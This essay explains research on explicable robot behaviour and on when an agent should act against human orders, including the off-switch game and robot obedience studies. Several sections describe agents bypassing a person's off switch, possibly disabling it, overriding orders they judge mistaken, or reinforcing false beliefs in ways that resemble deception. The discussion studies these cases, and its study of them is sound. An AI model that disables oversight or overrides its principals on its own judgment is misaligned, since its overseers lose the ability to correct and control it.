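When people interfere, the choice that surprises them may not be the best one. Suppose the open route takes 5 minutes and the covered route 8, but the groundskeeper stops the robot on 40% of its rainy trips along the open route, and each stop adds 10 minutes. In the rain, the open route takes 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 minutes on average, so a robot that only minimizes travel time will take the covered route. The groundskeeper's reaction is part of the dynamics, and a robot that can predict it needs no separate rule about expectations. A separate rule is useful for harms that the robot's model leaves out, such as a gradual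 loss of trust.

Such a rule creates a dilemma. Gong points out that an agent that overlooks people's beliefs will not act as they expect, while one that gives those beliefs too much weight will deviate from its intended purpose. A workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, warns that such deviations can have severe consequences.

### Distance from the expected plan

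Explicability, the match between an agent's behaviour and what an observer expects, comes from research on automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The planner that Kulkarni and colleagues describe tries to minimise

cost of the plan + distance from the expected plan

The observer expects the robot to follow the plan that would be most efficient given what the observer thinks the robot can do. The robot can't always follow that plan, because it may be impossible or far too inefficient in reality.

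Their distance measure combines three comparisons: which actions the plans contain, how each action prepares for the next, and which states the plans pass through. Comparing only the actions would miss some obvious oddities. For example, a car that moves left and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the distance between their plans would be zero.

To find out how these distances relate to people's judgements, the researchers asked 20 licensed drivers to watch simulated plans and mark each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. The researchers also asked the drivers how a car should behave and built the observer's model from the majority answers. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, for example. Ten people then judged new plans for 13 problems. They scored the explicable plan higher than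 an optimal plan in all 13, and in seven of these the explicable plan was suboptimal.

In a second experiment, a delivery robot's optimal plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while people expected it to make separate trips. Nine people scored the separate trips higher, and perhaps they were right, since the drink might spill on the device. When people's expectations contradict an agent's optimum, the agent's objective may be wrong.

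### Comparing whole distributions of trips

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, but a real robot slips or meets obstacles, so the same policy can produce many different trips. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), therefore compare the probabilities of whole trips. Their agent maximises

expected return − λ KL(p_agent ‖ p_expected)

Here p_agent is the probability of each trip under the agent's policy and the true dynamics, and p_expected is its probability under the policy the observer expects and the dynamics she believes are true. The divergence grows as the agent does things the observer thought unlikely. The reconciliation weight λ determines how much return the agent gives up to be explicable.

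For a single choice of route, this is the same mathematical problem as training with a KL penalty. The observer's expected policy replaces the reference policy, and λ replaces η, so the best policy is proportional to

expected probability × exp(return/λ)

Suppose the groundskeeper expects the robot to take the covered route with probability 0.9. The open route saves 3 minutes, so the odds that the robot takes it are (0.1/0.9) × exp(3/λ).

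| λ | Share of trips by the open route | Average delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.9 |
| 1.37 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 23% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 13% | 2.6 |

The robot defers to people's expectations less often when doing so would add more time to the trip. If the covered route took 30 minutes longer instead of 3, a robot with λ = 3 would take the open route on more than 99.9% of its trips.

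Even with a very large λ, the robot takes the open route one time in ten, because the groundskeeper gave that route a 10% probability. This is questionable, because the formula treats her uncertainty as if she expected the robot to vary its route. She may instead be 90% sure that the robot *always* stays under cover, in which case alternating between routes will hardly reassure her.

Her beliefs about the dynamics matter too. The table assumes that each route turns out as she predicts. If she gives the robot only an 80% chance of getting through the rain undamaged, its safe arrival is a small surprise, and the share of open trips at λ = 1 falls from 69% to 64%. Gong and Zhang note that their agent has an incentive to avoid places where the observer is wrong about the dynamics, as well as places where she expects a different action.

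### Asking which behaviour is more expected

To calculate the penalty, the agent needs to know what the observer expects. It could infer her reward function and believed dynamics separately, as GeReL and PrefBias do, but Gong and Zhang consider this impractical for real-world problems. They found a shortcut, because the penalty depends on her expectations only through the sum

u = log(believed probability of the outcome) + log(expected probability of the action)

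The researchers propose showing people pairs of short clips and asking which is more *expected*, not which is better. A neural network fits u to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent then treats u as an additional reward. Its total reward at each step becomes

r + λ(u + entropy of the outcome + entropy of the action)

Entropy is the average of −log(probability). It is zero when one result is certain and high when many results are about equally likely.

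The action-entropy term keeps the policy varied. Without it, the campus robot would always take the open route if λ were below 1.37 and always take the covered route if λ were above that. With it, the robot shifts gradually from the open route to the covered one as λ rises.

The entropy of the outcome draws the agent towards places where chance plays a larger part, such as ice for a robot. Gong and Zhang reason that the agent's choices matter less there, so its trips are more likely to resemble the expected ones. But if the observer judges the randomness correctly, u falls on average by exactly as much as the outcome's entropy rises, and the two cancel. If she misjudges it, only a penalty for her mistakes about the dynamics remains.

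Errors in the learned u can upset this balance. Gong and Zhang prove that only one function u reproduces the observer's expectations exactly, but finding it might require optimising over every possible pair of trips, which isn't feasible. They normalise the learned values instead, which also changes how much influence a given λ has.

### A pit, some ice and some sand

Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks, in which reaching the goal earned 100 points and falling into a pit lost 100. The simulated observers held much the same false beliefs as those in the PrefBias tests. They feared the edge of the pit and the icy road but trusted the sandy road, which trapped the robot in one task and slowed it in another.

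The explicable agent had three competitors. One maximised return and ignored the observer, and another learned only from her judgements of what was expected. The third used *policy shaping*, which learns a separate policy from each source and multiplies their probabilities. Average returns over 100 trips were:

| Task | Explicable agent | Return only | Expectations only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
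| Pit, one way round | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| Pit, two ways round | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
| Ice, or sand that traps the robot | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| Ice, or sand that slows the robot | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

The explicable agent detoured around the pit. It took the sandy road when that was merely slower, but when the sand would have trapped it, it took the icy road, even though the observer expected the sand. Policy shaping, which multiplies the two policies' action probabilities, failed badly on the trap. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the result is an even split, whether the wrong action wastes a minute or ruins the trip. The explicable agent accounts for the size of the loss through the factor exp(return/λ).

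In the task with the trap, the explicable agent earned more than the agent that optimized only for return. An agent that sacrifices some return can't earn more than the best policy would, so the return-only agent had probably not found that policy.

The paper also reports that the explicable agent had the highest explicability score in every task. Those scores are hard to interpret, because the maximum is zero by definition but many of the published scores are above 90. Each is close to the corresponding return, so perhaps the researchers added the return to the score. If so, the explicable agent matched expectations best in the pit tasks, but other agents matched them better on ice and sand.

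Gong repeated the four tasks with values of λ from 0 to 3. At low values the agent followed much the same path as the return-maximiser, and at high values its path was closer to the one the observer expected. He presents these results as drawings, without scores. When he gave the observers correct beliefs, the explicable agent behaved like the return-maximiser, as it should.

### Braking on a sleety road

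In a separate experiment with people, a simulated car was driving on a motorway when the car in front slowed abruptly. The road was slippery with sleet, so braking worked poorly and changing lanes earned the highest return.

Gong and Zhang first recruited 15 people online to help train the agents, and one failed a check on attention. Of the other 14, 12 expected the car to slow down effectively if it braked on sleet. Their ratings of what matters in driving, such as distance from the car in front, supplied the designed reward, and their comparisons of clips supplied the expectations. New participants then rated the trained agents from 1 to 10. Gong's dissertation also reports the returns:

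| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Mean rating (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | Changes lanes at once | 11.9 | 5.0 (2.3) |
| Expectations only | Brakes and stays in lane | 9.6 | 5.9 (2.2) |
| Explicable, λ = 2 | Brakes, then changes lanes | 11.0 | 7.6 (2.4) |

The explicable agent gave up about 8% of the return and received the highest rating. The agent that learned only from expectations came dangerously close to the car in front.

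The sample was very small. The paper reports 11 valid raters and the dissertation 15, but the published statistical test is consistent with 11. That test found a significant difference among the three agents (p = 0.037), although it treated the 33 ratings as coming from 33 different people. On the same assumption, the explicable agent scored higher than the return-maximiser by about 2.6 standard errors, but higher than the expectations-only agent by only about 1.7. These results are some evidence that people prefer the compromise to pure efficiency, and much weaker evidence that they prefer it to the behaviour they expect.

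Gong and Zhang think the return-maximiser scored badly because raters overestimated the brakes. The raters may also have thought a sudden lane change on sleet looked dangerous, whatever they believed about braking. In training, the method requires people to say which clip they expect, but the dissertation describes participants choosing the behaviour they *preferred*, so the learned u may mix what people expected with what they liked. The study measured ratings of short demonstrations, so it can't show whether explicable behaviour preserves trust or helps people work with a machine.

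### Explaining instead of giving way

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent that knows what people expect can conform to those expectations or try to change them with an explanation. Giving way delays the campus robot by 3 minutes, so an explanation that takes less than 3 minutes is better if it convinces the groundskeeper that the robot is waterproof.

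The explanation has to be quicker to beat a compromise. At λ = 1, the best mixture of routes adds 0.93 minutes of delay, and the remaining surprise counts as another minute, so the explanation must take less than about 1.9 minutes. An unreliable explanation is also worth less. If it works half the time and the robot gives way otherwise, explaining first is better than giving way immediately only if the explanation takes less than 1.5 minutes. But a successful explanation can save time on later trips as well, so even a 20-minute demonstration would save more time than it took by the seventh rainy trip.

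Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that weighs both options. It chooses a plan and an explanation together so as to minimise

number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan

subject to the condition that the plan looks optimal to the observer once she has heard the explanation. A high α makes the robot explain more and give way less.

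Their main example is a rescue robot in a damaged building, whose commander has an outdated map. The robot's best route passes through a collapsed wall, and it must report three changes to the map before that route makes sense to her. If it clears some rubble and takes a slower route, it must report only one. It has to explain something in either case, because rubble blocks the route she expects.

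Chakraborti and colleagues tested such plans in a game with 27 people. The plans had these averages:

| Plan | Facts explained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimum | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the person | 0 | 16 |

If we put these averages into the formula, the robot should follow its optimum and explain it when α is above 0.5. It should do what the person expects when α is below about 0.13, and choose the balanced plan in between.

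The players saw a route on a map and judged whether it was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 points for an explanation. They asked for explanations about as often with balanced plans as with the robot's optimum, because both looked wrong on their maps. So partly meeting expectations spared the robot some explaining but didn't make its plan look more sensible. But in the driving study, people liked the compromise best, perhaps because the car visibly did what they expected before it did anything else.

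Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was exactly what they should have expected. The designers had deliberately set heavy penalties for mistakes, which encouraged caution. But people also don't seem to always work out the best plan for themselves, although the planner is designed as if they do.

The planner also makes the strong assumptions that the robot knows what the observer believes and that she accepts what it tells her. Finding a good combination can be slow. In one simulated bartending problem, the search took 19 seconds when the observer was wrong about two facts and 93 minutes when she was wrong about ten.

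Sometimes a robot can't explain itself. A rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building may have very little bandwidth, and a commander in an emergency may have no attention to spare. Kulkarni and colleagues note that explicable behaviour may then be the only option. With more time, a robot can combine explicable behaviour with explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that after a software update, a robot could introduce and explain a few of its new manoeuvres at a time, while otherwise behaving as its user remembers.

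### Expectations behind a reward function

An agent's designer also has expectations. She writes a reward function to produce the behaviour she imagines, but she may leave something out if she is wrong about the environment's dynamics. In *expectation alignment*, a framework proposed in 2024, a reward function is misspecified if the agent's best behaviour under it fails to meet the designer's expectations.

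Suppose the designer of the parcel robot forgot the penalty for making people step aside because she believed the lobby was always empty. If she were right, her reward function would produce a robot that never disturbed anybody. A robot that knows the lobby is crowded can consider what she might have expected when she wrote the function and, before driving through the crowd, ask her whether it should avoid people.

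Here the robot uses the expectation as evidence about its goal. Explicable policy search instead takes the designed reward as given and treats the expectation as a second thing to satisfy. That is reasonable for the groundskeeper, who is wrong only about the rain. It would be a poor approach for the people who objected to carrying a drink beside an electronic device, because they had noticed a danger that the robot's objective underweighted.

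### Choosing λ, or setting a limit

The researchers set λ by hand in both the navigation tasks and the driving study. For each navigation task, they tuned it to a value between 2.0 and 2.8 that would bring out the differences from the other agents. Their results therefore show that some value produces sensible behaviour, but not that a designer could find it in advance.

The right value of λ also depends on the units of the reward, so the value that works for one robot is a poor guide to the value another needs. If the campus robot counts its delays in seconds, the 3 minutes become 180, and λ has to be 60 to produce the behaviour that λ = 1 produced before.

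A designer could choose λ by deciding how long a delay would justify surprising someone who is 90% sure of the other route. If 3 minutes is just long enough, λ should be 3/log 9, or about 1.37. But people may disagree about this. In the rescue game, players seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more often. Chakraborti and colleagues propose learning α from each person. Gong suggests letting λ vary with how far the observer's model is from the truth.

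Later work on safe explicable planning adds firm limits. In a version for reinforcement learning, the agent maximises explicability, but it must keep its return within a set distance of the optimum and satisfy safety constraints. Researchers have tried this in simulated environments and on a physical robot.

Suppose the campus robot may lose at most 0.6 minutes per trip on average. It can then take the covered route on no more than 20% of its trips, however firmly the groundskeeper expects it. A designer can judge a limit in minutes much more easily than a value of λ. The limit also helps when the observer thinks the best action is impossible. The KL penalty for that action is infinite, so with any λ above zero the agent never takes it, even to avoid a disaster. A limit on lost return can force the agent to take that action.

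Safety needs its own limit because a limit on average loss can still allow rare accidents. A robot allowed to lose an average of 0.6 minutes per trip could accept a 1% chance of an accident that its designer counted as a 60-minute loss. Even a separate safety limit depends on the agent's model of the dynamics. If the robot wrongly believes it is waterproof, it can satisfy the limit in its own calculations and still break down in the rain, whereas following the groundskeeper's expectation would have kept it dry.

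### When meeting an expectation confirms it

A robot that gives way to a false belief may strengthen it. Suppose a second groundskeeper has no idea whether the robot is waterproof and puts the chance at 50%. She thinks that a waterproof robot would take the open route on 90% of rainy trips and a vulnerable one on only 10%. If she sees it take the covered route once, she should lower the chance that it is waterproof to

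(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

After a second covered trip, the chance falls to about 1%. She will expect the covered route more strongly, so a robot that aims to be explicable has even more reason to take it. She may also hold back an urgent parcel until the rain stops.

Kulkarni and colleagues mention, as an extreme case for future study, that an agent could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them. The campus robot does not intend to deceive anyone, but the groundskeeper ends up with the same false belief. Sreedharan and colleagues warn more generally that an agent able to model people's beliefs can use that ability to manipulate them.

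Explicable policy search, like PrefBias, assumes fixed beliefs and so ignores this effect. Gong and Zhang defend the assumption for deep-seated biases but accept that it fails when someone lacks information. Gong suggests that an agent should be able to detect such gaps and teach people the true dynamics through its behaviour. The campus robot could take the open route through light rain while the groundskeeper is watching, which would surprise her but show her that water does it no harm. If it instead took the route she expects on 100 rainy trips, it would lose five hours and she would not learn that the rain is harmless.

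## When should an agent act against a stated preference?

The groundskeeper expected the campus robot to stay under cover but never told it to. One of the robot's owners might order it to take the covered route, or press a stop button on seeing it turn towards the open one. If the robot calculates that the owner is mistaken, it can no longer solve the problem by giving up a little return to look more predictable, and has to decide whether to obey.

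### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much it is worth to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only objective is to benefit her, and her response depends on what the action is actually worth to her.

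Let U be that worth, with 0 for doing nothing, and let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot compares

waiting: E[π(U) × U]

deciding alone: max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is worth the expected value of the actions the human allows. Deciding alone is worth the robot's own estimate of the action's value, or zero if that estimate is negative, because the robot would then switch itself off.

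Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. A robot that acts alone expects 7 − 3 = 4. What it expects from waiting depends on the person:

| Person | Good actions she allows | Bad actions she allows | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 7 |
| Right 95% of the time | 95% | 5% | 6.5 |
| Right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 4 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |
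| Distrustful | 20% | 0% | 1.4 |

The robot's best guess, that the action is good, is right 70% of the time. The robot therefore gains nothing by waiting for the person who is also right 70% of the time. It gains 2.5 points by waiting for the person who is right 95% of the time, because she stops nearly all the bad actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never has a reason to bypass a person who is always right. If the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait and let the person decide whether to block it. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one -10, and a blocked one 0. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good expects 9.9 from waiting and 9.8 from acting. But a robot that is certain its action is good has nothing to learn from the person, so it will bypass them if there is any chance they will block the action.

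An agent should sometimes act against a stated preference. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the correct goal of driving there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### When the agent's estimate is wrong

The robot can also do better by disobeying the distrustful person in the table, but only if the true chance of a good action is above about 56%. She never allows a bad action, but she blocks four in five good ones, so the robot estimates that acting alone is worth 4 and waiting for her is worth 1.4. If the true chance of a good action is 0.3, acting alone loses 4 on average, while waiting for her gains 0.6.

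Experience may not reveal the error. Every action that the distrustful person allows turns out well, so the robot sees a perfect record whether 70% or 30% of its proposals are good. She would allow 14% of all proposals if 70% were good and 6% if 30% were good, but a 14% approval rate could also come from a less distrustful person who allows nearly half of the good proposals when only 30% are good. To tell these two explanations apart, the robot needs to know how some of the vetoed actions would have turned out. The owner could agree to let it try a few on errands where a mistake does no harm.

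Overconfidence can also lead a robot to overrule a good judge. If the robot is 99% sure an action is right, it expects 9.8 points from acting and 9.4 from waiting for a person who is right 95% of the time. If the action's true chance of being right is 70%, the robot averages 2.5 points less by ignoring her than by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value a robot produced at different levels of uncertainty about what people want. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't fix the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too unsure will defer so much that it is hardly any use.

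Whether the robot should defer to a person can depend on the stakes. In one version of the game, people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who is right 95% of the time about actions worth ±10 is then right only 57% of the time about actions worth ±1. If the robot is again 70% sure, waiting for her on the small decision is worth 0.27, while acting alone is worth 0.4. So the robot should consult her about large decisions and make small ones itself. But this advice assumes that she makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and someone who is terrified of water damage may judge worst when she thinks the most is at stake.

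The game also leaves out some things that matter in practice. Waiting takes no time, the robot makes only one decision, and the person's response is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn what she wants another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### Inferring a preference from fallible orders

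In the off-switch game, a robot that waits for the person's decision can't override it once she presses the switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides each time whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, but it can learn from her earlier orders.

Suppose a robot's owner chooses between the same two routes every day, and random slips make her order the wrong one 20% of the time. A robot that always obeys takes the right route 80% of the time. A robot that watches nine orders and then follows the majority is right 98% of the time. To do better than the obedient robot, it has to disobey her on days when she slips.

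If the owner is right only 60% of the time, the same robot will be right 73% of the time after nine orders. That is 13 percentage points better than obedience, compared with 18 for the more careful owner. But as the orders accumulate, the robot's advantage approaches 40 points with the careless owner and only 20 with the careful one. Milli and colleagues also found in their simulations that an agent can gain more in the long run from disobeying an unreliable person, but takes longer to learn what she wants.

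They also prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person is never wrong. This robot starts with a correct prior for what people want and a correct model of how they err. After each order, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward given everything it has seen. Since following the latest order is always one of its options, considering the others can't lower its expected reward.

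The proof holds for systematic mistakes as well as random ones, but only if the robot models them correctly. A robot that assumes all mistakes are random will still misread the covered-route rater's fear of rain damage as a preference for shelter.

### How a missing reason makes an agent disobedient

The robot can also be wrong about what people might care about. Suppose it has three routes, which take 5, 8 and 12 minutes, and its model contains only travel time. The owner orders the 8-minute route because the other two pass a library where students are sitting exams. In the robot's model, the 5-minute route is best if she likes short trips, and the 12-minute route is best if she likes long ones. Neither preference favours the 8-minute route, so the robot will disobey her however often she repeats the order.

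In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed from the robots' models some of the features that determined what the person wanted. The robots then obeyed too rarely, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robots obey more than they needed to, but they still eventually outperformed a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many possible explanations of an order rather than too few.

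They also found advantages in a simpler learner, the *maximum-likelihood* robot, which ignores any prior and picks the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable. It follows a person's first order whenever some reward function in its model could explain it, whereas the theoretically best robot may disobey that order because of its prior. A wrong assumption about how random the person's mistakes are also doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, because it only rescales the inferred rewards, but it can change the theoretically best robot's actions.

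Milli and colleagues based a test for missing features on this tendency to obey first orders. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had received. If its model is adequate, its choice should nearly always match the order. If too many choices don't match, the robot stops relying on its inferences and keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

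The test would catch the problem with the three routes but miss it if there were only two, because the robot could explain an order for the 8-minute route by assuming that the owner likes long trips. It would also miss the covered-route rater's false belief, because liking shelter would fully explain her orders. So passing the test doesn't make it safe for a robot to overrule people.

### Instructions and intentions

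Some apparent disobedience is just understanding what a person means. Horter, in *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, imagines a woman coming home and telling a robot with a heavy bag of groceries to "just toss it wherever". If the robot threw the eggs across the kitchen, it would be following her words, but she would be rightly annoyed.

*Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?*, which Horter and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on human-robot interaction, found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to act on the intent behind their words rather than on the literal instruction. This supports the robot that puts the groceries down carefully, because the person with the groceries would immediately agree that she didn't mean "toss". It is weaker support for a robot that thinks its owner's considered choice is a mistake, since the owner who wants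 the robot under cover means exactly what she says.

An instruction often includes steps that the person doesn't care about, so asking what has to be true at the end can tell a robot which steps it may change. *Distill* (2026) describes a hospital robot that has to make sure a patient gets ibuprofen and a doctor in intensive care gets an X-ray file. In one version of the study, the researchers gave these outcomes to online participants and observed whether the system could guide participants towards instructions that achieved them. The researchers could then check whether the system understood an instruction, because they already knew what the person was trying to achieve. In another version, participants chose their own outcomes.

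### The charge of paternalism

An agent acts paternalistically when it overrides someone's choice for her own good. It may be wrong about what is good for her, but people can object even when it is right. An adult shouldn't have to explain why she wants her car to take the slow road home, and many people would rather make some mistakes than have a machine correct them.

The model used by Milli and colleagues assumes that a person loses nothing when a robot ignores her order, as long as the result is good. If she cares about making the decision herself, the robot's model of her preferences is missing a feature, and their simulations suggest that such a robot will obey too little. In the off-switch example, waiting for the distrustful person was worth 2.6 points less than acting alone. If she minds the robot acting without her permission by more than that, the robot should wait even if it has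 judged the action correctly.

The objection is stronger at scale. A bossy friend interferes with a few people, but a company can build the same judgement about what is good for people into every copy of a model. If that judgement is wrong, it will be wrong in the same way for all the model's users.

One reply is that an agent can serve a person's own goal by acting against her stated preference. If the owner orders the robot across a road because she hasn't seen a van coming, staying put does what she wants, since she wants the robot to arrive intact. This defence works for factual mistakes that she would admit once she noticed them, like those of the visitors who look the wrong way before crossing. It also requires that the robot has no time to warn her. It doesn't cover the tired rater who prefers comfort to advice, because comfort may be what she really wants.

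An agent may also be justified in acting against a stated preference if the person consented in advance. Suppose someone tells her assistant not to let her email her former partner after midnight, then at 1 a.m. orders it to send a message. Whatever the assistant does, it will go against something she said. It can reasonably refuse because she made the rule herself, but she may have changed her mind for a good reason. Holding the message until morning and asking her again would respect both instructions fairly well.

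Horter and colleagues give biased labels less weight in training, partly on the grounds that people will use a model that has inherited a rater's bias and may accept its advice with little questioning. This is a better argument for discounting a label than for disobeying a user. A rater's choice affects strangers who never agreed to her bias, whereas a user who makes a poor decision about her own evening mostly affects herself. The argument is also a reason for caution in correcting labels, because users who don't question a model's advice won't notice when the judge has "corrected" a sound preference.

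### Comply, ask, explain or override

An agent that disagrees with an instruction can usually do something less drastic than override it. Suppose the owner orders the campus robot to take the covered route in the rain. The robot is 90% sure that she is only worried about its electronics, but there is a 10% chance that she has a reason it doesn't know about, such as a parcel that will be ruined if it gets wet. The open route saves 3 minutes, but a ruined parcel is as bad as an hour's delay. Talking to her takes half a minute.

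If the robot asks whether she has any other reason, it can take the open route when she says no. If it explains that it is waterproof and then complies, it takes the open route only if she withdraws the order. Suppose the explanation persuades her 80% of the time when she is worried about the electronics, and never when she has another reason. The expected savings are:

| Response | Calculation | Minutes saved |
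|---|---|---|
| Comply | | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Explain, then comply | 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Override | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 60 | −3.3 |

Asking is better than overriding whenever the question takes less time than the expected damage, which is 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes here. Even if the robot were 99% sure of her reason, the expected damage would be 0.6 minutes, so the half-minute question would still be slightly better. Asking is also better than complying whenever the question takes less time than the robot expects to save.

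*Reversibility* can change this. If the robot could notice the problem with the parcel and turn back, losing only 3 minutes, overriding would save 2.4 minutes on average, a little more than asking. A software agent that disagrees with a file name can use the name it was given and mention the alternative, because anyone can rename the file later. If the user tells it to delete the only backup of a database, and it suspects that somebody still needs the data, it should ask first.

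The size of the stakes matters separately from reversibility, both to the calculation and to how much control people want. Earlier research found that users want household robots to have more autonomy in simple tasks and less in complex ones. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) proposes that risk affects this preference more directly than complexity does. For example, arranging medicine bottles is simple, but a mistake could be dangerous, so people might want to keep control of it.

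The robot's *evidence of a bias* should come from something other than the disagreement itself. Otherwise, it will count every veto as another proof that the person is irrational. As with raters, explaining the facts can provide such evidence. If the owner hears that the robot is waterproof and still wants it under cover, the chance that she has another reason rises from 10% to

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36%

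and overriding her now would cost almost 20 minutes on average.

It also matters who would be worse off if the robot obeyed. If only the owner will wait longer for her parcel, the robot can explain and then comply. The objection from paternalism largely disappears when an instruction would hurt somebody else. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that robots must be able to reject commands that violate moral norms and could harm people. Mirsky and Stone describe a less serious case, in which an operator steers a drone into a wall. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics rank obedience above a robot's own safety, so they would make the drone obey, even though the crash benefits nobody and the drone's owner may have to pay for it.

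Refusing an order is usually safer than doing something else instead, because the person can still find another way to get what she wants. An article in Time describes a robot with a rule that permits it to refuse an action that could possibly cause harm, but not to substitute another action. Almost any action could possibly cause harm, including delivering a parcel across a road, so the robot also has to compare how likely and how serious the harms are. Refusing may itself be dangerous if the robot is carrying somebody's medicine.

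The support for these four responses is uneven:

| Response | Where it fits best | Results that support it | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Little is at stake, or the agent has reason to doubt its model | In simulations, robots with missing features sometimes did worse than obedient ones | People have a right to make their own mistakes |
| Ask | Serious or permanent harm is possible and there is time for an answer | A proof that waiting for a person who judges correctly never does harm if the wait is free | Real people will understand the question and answer it well |
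| Explain, then comply | The person has a fact wrong and would bear most of the cost | None of the results above test this response | She should have the last word once she knows the fact |
| Override or refuse | Others would suffer, or the person can't judge and there is no time to ask | A proof that an agent with a correct model can do better than obedience | Preventing harm to others justifies disobedience |

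The proofs justify overriding people only if the agent knows how they make mistakes and what they could care about. The proofs don't show designers how to recognise such an agent, and Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

Research with human participants provides more evidence on how a robot should refuse. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier work on unethical commands in an online study of 200 people. Their results support the earlier conclusion that a robot's response should be proportionate to the offence but use only some of the ways in which people rebuke one another. A robot that refuses to help with a minor rule violation should therefore not respond as severely as it would to a crime.
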